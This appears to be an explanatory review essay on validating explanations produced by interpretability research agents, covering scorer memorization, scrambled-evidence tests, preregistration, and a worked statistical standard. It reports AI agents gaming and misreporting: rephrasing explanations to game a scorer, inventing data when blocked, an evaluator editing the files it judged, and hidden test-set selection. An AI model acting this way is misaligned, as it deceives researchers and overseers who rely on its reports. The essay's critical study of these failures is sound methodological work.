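Haklay and colleagues point out that this comparison does not measure the quality of the agent's research process, such as whether it tests its ideas on new kinds of sentences. That is true, but better research should eventually produce better explanations, and the comparison showed no sign of them. The comparison may also have been too weak to detect them, because GPT-5 had only two to seven clusters to choose from. In the end-year task, one cluster consists entirely of heads and the other entirely of MLPs, so a judge could match every component by its type alone.

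The published answers are also imperfect. Besides the "previous-token" head that often attends elsewhere, Haklay and colleagues checked 40 heads in the box task whose published role is to fetch the correct object. Only 12 of the 40 gave that object their highest attention in more than half of the 500 examples, and one did so in just 2 percent. An agent that described that head accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published answer.

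### What Claude already knew

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the GPT-2 circuit for naming the recipient, giving it one example sentence, no experiments and no web access. The answer they print assigns 16 of the 18 heads, by layer and number, to their published roles. GPT-5 recalled less but still placed six heads correctly.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and its results were imperfect even though it knew the answer. However, one description from the one-pass system called a head a "name mover", the original researchers' term.

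Memorization by the judge, GPT-5, could also raise the score. The agent's summary for one head begins "Layer 9, Head 9". If GPT-5 received that wording, it could have matched the layer and head numbers to a memorized role without using the rest of the summary. Researchers could check for this by giving the judge only those numbers and measuring how often it still picks the published role.

A model can also guess well without remembering anything. Claude repeatedly said it did not recognise the box circuit, but then often outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have documented few such mechanisms, so an informed guess has a good chance of being close.

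### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The scrambled result has the same numbers in random order, and α sets the amount of noise from 0 to 1. This test used the GPT-2 circuit that Claude remembered. If Claude were only reciting, its accuracy would be the same at every noise level.

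Accuracy fell sharply for both systems when α was above 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their performance. At lower values, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude was relying on memory or that it could still interpret the evidence despite the noise.

The second possibility is realistic. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, about 0.35 stays on the name, and a false peak of about 0.52 usually lands on some other word. If the scrambling differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the real one stays on the recipient, so the pattern is visible across ten prompts. But a model that had memorized the head's role could also use that to pick the right peak.

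A sharper test would give the heads false numbers, so that the agent's memory and the evidence point to different roles. Another approach is to review the research itself. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) presents an unfinished system, MechEvalAgent, that checks whether an agent's work follows its plan, whether its experiments can be reproduced, and whether its findings generalise. An agent that ran poor experiments and then recited the right answer could fail such a review.

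### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. An attention head has a KQ part, which determines where it looks, and an OV part, which determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each part separately and define the distance between two heads as

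distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes.

They measured these distances on 40 examples per task and used them to calculate a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single head, this score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The average over all heads is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and negative when many heads are closer to another cluster than to their own.

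| Task | Random clusters | Published clusters | Agent, average | One pass, average | Correlation with published grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

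The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published clusters. It is positive in four tasks and close to zero in the Pythia task. Both systems beat random clusters in every task, but neither consistently beats the other.

The measure doesn't rely on a language model's opinion, but it scores only how an agent groups the heads. An agent could group them perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get a perfect score. An agent that recited the published clusters from memory would also score as well as the experts. Swaps can mislead too, because exchanging two heads with little influence changes little, even if the heads do different things. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

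They also suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs. This is reasonable, but the winning score is then a poor measure of the agent's usual performance. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the published clusters' score, while its average was −0.02. Given how much its groupings varied, we would expect the best of 15 to score about 0.28.

### An agent that could call its own scorer

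Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent in late 2025 to correct faults they had found in Delphi's explanations. They had checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of the 19 described the inputs that activated a feature, although the feature's effect on the next word explained it better.

The agent could write examples to try to disprove its hypothesis, strengthen a feature to see how the model's output changed, and score a draft explanation at any time. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and evaluated the explanations for both the agent and Delphi.

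On one feature, the agent tested four theories over five rounds. It then rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to improve the score by 2 percent, without investigating the feature any further. Chance could easily produce a gain of that size. If the scores of equally good wordings varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 45 would average about 2.2 points above the mean.

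The scorer influenced the agent in other ways too. The agent rarely used the tool for examining a feature's effect on the output, because the results did not raise its score. In several runs, the agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, a style that scored well. A simple script that tried several writing strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

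Human experts also explained features, using prompt tests and the same kind of intervention on the output. The table shows the average scores on the 27 features that all three methods explained.

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
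| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The agent's experiments, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, brought no measurable improvement over Delphi.

### Were the human explanations worse?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' explanations were better but that the scorer could not use them. In their view, careful people notice the weaker activations, which make up more than 98 percent of the total and are much less tidy than the strongest ones. The experts therefore added qualifications that made their explanations harder for the scorer to apply, while the automated methods learned to write ones it could apply easily. The simpler possibility is that the experts' explanations predicted the features badly.

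Results for one feature support Parkhamchuk and Payne. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent. Every passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both correctly would rate the expert's lower only if some passages contained one of the extra phrases but didn't activate the feature. Such passages would be far too rare to explain a drop of nearly 40 points unless the test deliberately included them, so the scorer probably misapplied the longer explanation.

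By contrast, an expert described another feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing, both below chance. An explanation that was only hard to apply should score near chance, so this one seems to have led the scorer to choose the wrong passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation was accurate in manual testing, but that is weak support if the expert who wrote it also chose the tests.

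The expert described a third feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. This description scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent. The expert may well have been right about what the feature does, but detection is the wrong test of that description because it only measures how well a description identifies the passages that activate the feature.

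The experts also wrote their explanations to meet five criteria set by Parkhamchuk and Payne, such as covering edge cases and defining a clear scope. Meeting these criteria does not show that an explanation predicts well. The experts were almost level on the embedding scores, but this doesn't show whether their explanations predict well either, because that measure hardly distinguished between any of the methods.

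The evidence that the agent was gaming the scorer is strong because it comes from the record of what the agent did. It is still unclear whether the experts' explanations were better. Researchers could test this by removing the names from all three sets of explanations and asking new people to use them to predict activations on new passages that cover the full range of activation strengths.

### A scorer from another model family

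The easiest remedy is to use a scorer from a different developer. Several studies have found that language models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. But two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower.

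A judge's preference for its own answers, or for those of its model family, is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a judge may favour its own wrong answer because the question is hard and the judge makes mistakes. It recommends checking how often the judge favours an equally poor answer from another model. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrected for differences in answer quality in its own data and found no significant family preference for any of three models.

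The size of the problem therefore depends on the judge and the task. Scoring the same explanations with judges from two model families takes little extra work, and a large difference between the scores would be a warning. But a judge from a different family can still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a finding that judges favour models that behave like themselves, even outside their own family.

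These studies are about judges that grade answers, so they apply most directly to judges that compare the wording of explanations. When a scorer predicts activations, a bias toward an explanation doesn't help, because each prediction is checked against the target model. The main risk for such a scorer is that it interprets the words of an explanation the same way the agent does, as with "transport". Using a different model family doesn't remove shared memory either. Haklay and colleagues paired Claude with GPT-5, and both models already had knowledge of the published circuit.

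### Describing results without knowing the hypothesis

An agent that expects trains may also see trains in an ambiguous image. MAIA can ask a new instance of its model that hasn't seen the earlier experiments to describe the images, but MAIA decides when to do this. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. An agent whose hypothesis seems to be working is less likely to ask, although that is when confirmation bias is most dangerous. It would be safer to have the new instance describe the images from every experiment, without telling it which ones should activate the unit. Even then, it would share the agent's general assumptions because it is the same model.

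*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) builds blinding into its procedure. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviours in language models and edits the prompts to find their causes. Before any experiment, CHIVE fixes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and a separate model answers that question for every response. Another model describes each edit without knowing its effect, so the description cannot reveal the result.

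### Scoring without the explanation

A scorer can sometimes predict well with no explanation at all. If it reads ten passages together and five are about trains, it may guess that those five activate the unit. Researchers can measure this by running the same scorer on the same inputs without the explanation:

contribution of the explanation = score with it − score without it

If a scorer gets 80 percent right with an explanation and 76 percent without, for instance, the explanation has contributed only four points.

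Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of baseline to test interpretability tools. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled the model.

They turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were also plausible, because CHIVE's investigating agent had considered them worth testing. The correct answers came from running the target model, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation.

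A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations:

- **An activation oracle** answers questions about the activations in words.
- **A natural-language autoencoder** describes the activation at each chosen token.
- **A sparse autoencoder** lists the most active features, with their labels.

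The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Without the first row, a researcher could easily have mistaken Claude's 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder for evidence that the tool works.

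A Claude model had also run the investigations, so Karvonen and colleagues added GPT-5.5 and Gemini partly to check that Claude was not just predicting the results of experiments that a similar model had designed. They also repeated the test on all 4,433 claims, without using language models to select clear cases, and the tools still gave no benefit.

The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed Claude's answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned the edited detail and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only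 3 of 479 true claims.

The same baseline helps show where a hypothesis came from. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without the cause. The published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts every time. The tool may still have helped the researchers, but a correct hypothesis alone is little evidence that it did.

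### Predicting new experiments

CHIVE's test also applies to explanations in words. A scorer reads an explanation and predicts the result of an experiment that the explanation's author did not choose. Running the experiment on the target model then shows whether the prediction was right. A vague or recited explanation gets credit only if it helps with the prediction.

The result still depends on which model does the scoring. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted the effects of prompt edits. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, which predicted more accurately from the conversation alone. Many of the explanations were confident and specific but wrong. A researcher who tested them only with a weak scorer would have concluded that they were useful.

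The researchers also had a language model check whether an explanation named the right cause. All the trained models improved on this measure, but the researchers called it "somewhat circular" because the same pipeline had produced both the training data and the test. They treated the result as preliminary.

The finding that the tools did not help is limited in scope. CHIVE explains behaviour rather than individual units, and most of the behaviours were fairly simple. The predictors could only read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would have meant running the experiment, or something close to it. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where the planted concept often stands out in the activations.

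The comparison matters most where nobody can check the answer directly. Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models, for example to support a claim that a model considered it legitimate to bypass permissions. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies do not compare the tool with someone who only reads the transcript, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tool added. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

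## A validation standard applied to one explanation

The precautions against circular validation work best in a fixed order, because a researcher who takes one too late may already have spoiled the test. The standard below puts them in order. It is a proposal that no journal, laboratory or regulator has adopted.

### The standard

1. Fix the test before the agent starts. The researcher writes down the population of inputs, the activation above which the unit counts as active, the metric, the number of test inputs and the result that would count as failure. The test inputs go where the agent cannot read them.
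2. Log every query and candidate. A program outside the agent records each probe input, activation, explanation and score, including those from abandoned runs.
3. Freeze the explanation. The agent submits one final wording, and nobody edits it afterwards.
4. Test it once. A separate scorer predicts activations for the reserved inputs from the explanation alone.
5. Run the controls. The same pipeline explains null cases and planted rules, and the scorer repeats its predictions without the explanation.
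6. Report the result with its uncertainty and the number of attempts, whether or not the explanation passed.

If the explanation fails, the failure stays in the log, and any revised version needs new test inputs.

The first step is a form of preregistration, in which researchers commit publicly to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes it for studies of how AI agents behave, with a template in which researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Those studies usually have no test set to hold out, so a researcher could try many designs and register the one that worked. Interpreter agents have an advantage here because they cannot fit their explanations to reserved inputs they have never seen, however much they explore.

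The log has to come from outside the agent because agents sometimes misreport their own work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two coding agents correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis. When the instructions nudged them towards the published result, both made up plausible output instead, partly from numbers in the paper.

The agent should not set the pass mark either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes agents that were told to pick, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent's share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, a change within the margin of error, but its verdict on the hypothesis flipped.

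### Three grades of claim

| Grade | Evidence | Uses it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | In-loop scores, or any score on inputs that shaped the explanation | Deciding what to study next, searching a catalogue of features |
| Tested on held-out data | One test of a frozen explanation, with controls | Publishing the explanation with its error rates, comparing methods, predicting activations on similar text if the error rates are low enough |
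| Replicated | A second pipeline, with its own model, probe inputs and test data, reaches an explanation that makes similar predictions | Supporting an audit or a safety decision, alongside other evidence |

The grade describes how well researchers know an explanation's accuracy, not how accurate it is. For example, two pipelines can agree on an explanation that misses a third of the activating inputs. The grade also covers only the claim the researchers tested, so a replicated account of what activates a unit is not evidence of how the unit affects the model's output.

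Researchers should compare two explanations by their predictions on the same inputs, since explanations with different wording, such as "trains" and "rail travel", may mean the same thing. For a unit that rarely activates, they should look only at inputs where at least one explanation predicts activation, because both predict no activation on all the others.

A second pipeline is informative only if it differs from the first in ways that could have changed the answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 for the circuit that names the recipient in a sentence, using thousands of combinations of settings from published code. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. The program produced statements for 7,561 combinations, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed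 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28 percent) placed it in the late layers.

Mahale proposes that companies file such evidence with a regulator only if nearly all reasonable settings produce the same statement, and even the loosest version of this rule requires 80 percent. The study covers one small model and one task, and circuits may be less stable than descriptions of single units. Still, an analyst who reran the search with the original settings would have seen none of this disagreement.

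Researchers can also replicate with a language model that did not exist when they fixed the procedure. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They took two tasks with no real effect and found prompts and settings that made a model report one anyway. The false effect disappeared in the next model released in about 73 percent of cases, and in 6 of 7 cases in a preregistered run.

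Chance explains part of this. One task used 100 pairs of food diaries, and a false effect was counted when the model picked the second day at least 53 percent of the time. Random choice would reach that threshold in about 31 percent of runs, so an effect due to chance alone would disappear in 69 percent of repeats. This hardly matters for an interpreter agent, because explanations that succeed by chance also need to be caught.

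### A worked example

Suppose a unit in a language model activates on 1 percent of passages of ordinary web text. The researcher reserves all the text from certain websites and lets the agent explore the rest. The agent writes six explanations, tests each on ten prompts that should activate the unit and ten that should not, and submits the one with the best in-loop score. That explanation, "passages about train travel", was right on 19 of its 20 prompts.

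Luck alone would rarely produce that score, since the chance that at least one of six useless explanations would get 19 or more right is about 1 in 8,000. But the agent wrote the prompts itself, so the score is weak evidence that the explanation holds for activating text the agent did not think of.

The researcher now draws 200 activating and 200 non-activating passages at random from the reserved websites. The scorer reads the frozen explanation and makes these predictions:

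| | Predicted to activate | Predicted not to activate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit activates | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Unit does not activate | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Three figures follow directly:

sensitivity = 130 / 200 = 65%

false-positive rate = 4 / 200 = 2%

precision in the balanced test = 130 / (130 + 4) ≈ 97%

Overall, 326 of the 400 predictions (about 82 percent) are correct, compared with 95 percent in the loop. The drop comes partly from choosing the best of six, which inflated the loop's score, and partly from the change from the agent's prompts to ordinary text.

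The 97 percent applies only where half of all passages activate the unit. In 10,000 ordinary passages, about 100 activate it, and the explanation catches 65 of them. Of the other 9,900, it wrongly predicts activation for 2 percent, or 198. Therefore

precision at the natural rate = 65 / (65 + 198) ≈ 25%

Three out of four predicted activations would be wrong.

Each percentage also needs an interval. Wilson's formula suits proportions from small samples:

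(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of inputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For sensitivity, p = 0.65 and n = 200 give 58 to 71 percent. For the false-positive rate, p = 0.02 and n = 200 give about 0.8 to 5.0 percent.

The uncertainty in the false-positive rate has a large effect on precision. At the natural rate, precision would be about 46 percent with a false-positive rate of 0.8 percent, and about 12 percent with a rate of 5.0 percent. The uncertainty in sensitivity would move precision only between about 23 and 26 percent.

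Nearly all the uncertainty about precision therefore comes from four passages. If the researcher cares most about precision, it would be better to have the scorer read ordinary reserved passages until it has predicted activation for 200 of them, which would take about 7,600 passages. If 50 of the 200 activated the unit, the interval for precision would be 20 to 31 percent. The researcher has to choose this plan before the test, not after seeing a disappointing interval.

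For the controls, suppose the researcher runs the pipeline 20 times on shuffled activations, and the best null explanation gets 55 percent of its 400 predictions right. The real explanation gets 82 percent right, more than any of the 20 null explanations, so p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. Without any explanation, the scorer gets 52 percent right. In tests with planted concepts, the pipeline finds both concepts for only 6 of the 30 units that respond to two.

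An honest report could then read:

> Our explanation is that the unit activates on passages about train travel, and we grade it "tested on held-out data". The agent tried six explanations on 120 prompts. We kept the one with the best in-loop score, 19 of 20, and tested it once on 400 passages from websites the agent had not seen. It predicted activation for 130 of 200 activating passages (sensitivity 65%, 95% interval 58 to 71%) and for 4 of 200 non-activating passages. The unit activates on about 1% of ordinary web text. At that rate, we estimate that 25% of predicted activations are correct (roughly 12 to 46%, allowing only for uncertainty in the false-positive rate). All 20 null runs scored lower, and the scorer got 52% right without the explanation. When we plant a unit with two concepts, our pipeline usually misses the second, so this unit may also respond to something else. We did not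 test other languages, the unit's effect on the output, or whether the pattern depends on training.

A less careful researcher could have reported "95 percent accuracy" and "97 percent precision". Both figures are calculated correctly, but together they would badly mislead readers about the explanation.

The agent can now use the 70 missed passages for discovery. If many of them are about ferries and buses, it might revise its explanation to "public transport", which would again be an exploratory claim.

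### Why 20 test inputs are too few

Suppose the researcher had used only 20 held-out inputs and the explanation had been correct on 17. The score would be 85 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval would run from 64 to 95 percent, so the explanation could be mediocre or excellent.

| Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64 to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77 to 91% |
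| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79 to 89% |
| 850 of 1,000 | 85% | 83 to 87% |

The more familiar formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give 69 to 101 percent for the 20 inputs. If all 20 predictions were correct, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the explanation were certain to be perfect, while Wilson's formula would give 84 to 100 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated evaluations of language models with known accuracies. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. They recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one. The exact interval is also valid but usually wider than necessary. For a score of 17 out of 20, it runs from 62 to 97 percent.

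All these intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that when several questions share a text, the usual formula fails on small samples, even with the standard correction for grouping. Test prompts that share a template have the same problem.

Sample size should also be judged by the number of inputs behind each figure rather than the total. Only about ten of 1,000 ordinary passages would activate this unit, so a figure based only on activating passages would rest on about ten inputs.

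### Other ways to judge research agents

Tan judges interpretability agents by coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. Coherence means that the plan, code and conclusions match. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version of the evaluation system, which reads an agent's plan and report, reruns its code, and fills in a yes-or-no checklist.

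The evaluation covered 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90 percent had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one coherence failure. These rates exaggerate the problem, because a single failed item counted as a failure, a pass required three passing runs, and many failures were ordinary software errors. Other failures were more serious. One agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although the circuit it had found performed at −4.2 percent of the full model's level. Another calculated its main measure on the first 20 examples without disclosing this.

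The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. The reviewers were three of the researchers, and each piece of research had one reviewer. Tan had said in his earlier talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such an evaluator, and this comparison is only a start. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was judging so that it could justify a pass.

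The checklist would catch an agent that misreported its experiments, but a circular validation could easily pass. No item covers whether the agent chose its explanation by the same score it reports. The replication uses the same model in a new session, so it is likely to share the first session's assumptions. A finding counts as general if it holds for one new example, and the evaluator may try up to three times to find a suitable model or dataset. If a finding held in only 30 percent of new cases, three independent attempts would produce at least one success 66 percent of the time.

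Goodfire, a company that uses agents for interpretability research, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that agents tend to be optimistic. An agent might invent data when a bug blocks the real experiment, describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", highlight the one input in a hundred that worked, or accept a suspicious 100 percent accuracy as a breakthrough. Goodfire recommends using a second agent as a critic, keeping code and results together in notebooks, and running several agents on the same question in parallel.

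A critic and a notebook both make the log more useful. Goodfire also treats agreement between parallel agents as replication, but copies of one model that start from the same exemplars may all produce the explanation "trains". Their agreement mostly shows that the procedure gives stable results, so it should not raise a claim to the replicated grade.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of selective reporting. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah audited two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Both systems score their own experiments to decide which one to develop or report. The auditors gave the systems sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation data, then reversed the order of the test results so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score. They changed nothing else.

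| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | The AI Scientist v2: original | The AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test results to choose experiments. If they had ignored those results, they would have chosen the same experiments both times. The winning test score therefore no longer measured performance on unseen data. Neither system trained on the test data, so a check for that more obvious error would have found nothing. Both also sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had made up, and did not always disclose this in the paper.

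Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for four kinds of error, including this one. With only the finished paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time, though it raised a false alarm for 30 percent of the sound projects. The auditors had planted some of the errors, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the comparison is still good evidence for requiring a log.

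*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the logs and code from two case studies and found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative findings. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents misrepresent results, though newer agents may well be more careful. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's own caution provides no statistical guarantee, and proposes selective replay to detect selective reporting and correct for it.

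*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and concludes that none of four common families of interpretability methods meets all three criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says researchers should state their null hypothesis, uncertainty and scope, as they would in a clinical trial. The proposed standard is narrower than either. It covers only explanations that predict a unit's behaviour, so it can specify the test down to the number of inputs.

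### Cost, statistical power and speed

Applying the standard to one unit takes little compute or money. If 1 percent of passages activate the unit, the researcher has to run about 20,000 passages through the target model to find 200 that do, and can reuse the same passages for every other unit. The null runs add about $20 at MAIA's prices.

Running the full procedure on millions of features is impractical and unnecessary. A researcher can test a random sample of a few hundred, publish the distribution of scores, and mark the remaining explanations as exploratory. Anyone who wants to rely on one of those explanations can then test it.

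Vaccaro argues that low cost makes it easy to try many versions of an experiment until one works. This is a reply to economists who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. A simulation in the same paper supports Vaccaro's reply. It tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, so rerunning only the published version would not have revealed the other results.

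Reserving data reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, when activating inputs are scarce. Suppose only 60 passages in a collection activate a unit, and the researcher reserves half of them. If the explanation matches 20 of those 30, the interval for its sensitivity is 49 to 81 percent. Using all 60 would narrow the interval but inflate the estimate.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues answer the same complaint from neuroscientists. If the most powerful correct analysis is still too weak, they say, the researcher should collect more data or accept that the study has not shown an effect. A researcher willing to risk more false positives can choose a looser threshold, such as p < 0.1, which tells readers how much risk was taken. A circular analysis also increases false positives, but by an unknown amount. Kriegeskorte and colleagues add that splitting the data can even help,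 because exploring one half lets the researcher test a more specific hypothesis on the other, which usually takes less data than testing a vague one.

Most of the standard doesn't restrict exploration, which should ease the last worry, that rules made in advance will slow discovery. The agent can follow any lead, write any prompt and revise its explanation as often as needed, as long as the log is running. Vaccaro would also let researchers depart from a registered plan if they disclose and justify the change, and adapt a study by rules written beforehand, such as a rule that the test will continue until it includes 200 activating passages.

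Reserving inputs still has a drawback, because they may include the example that the agent needed. Keeping the test set no larger than necessary for the required precision will limit this problem.

### Questions for a reviewer

Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise reviewers not to accept a result unless they are sure that circular analysis could not have produced it. They also warn that a clean null run is not enough to show that an analysis is sound. For an agent's explanation, a reviewer can ask:

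1. Which of the test inputs, or close relatives of them, had the agent or its developers seen before?
2. How many explanations, runs and units did they try, and where are the results of the ones they left out?
3. Did anyone change the explanation, the metric or the activation threshold after seeing a test result?
4. Who chose the test inputs, and could those inputs include something that the explanation fails to mention?
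5. How often does the unit activate on ordinary inputs, and what is the precision at that rate?
6. How many independent activating and non-activating inputs lie behind each percentage, and how wide are the intervals?
7. What does the whole pipeline score when there is nothing to explain, and which planted rules does it miss?
8. How well does the scorer do without the explanation, and does a scorer from another developer give similar results?
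9. Could the agent or the scorer have learned the answer from a published paper?
10. Does the conclusion go beyond the test, for example from what activates the unit to what the unit does?
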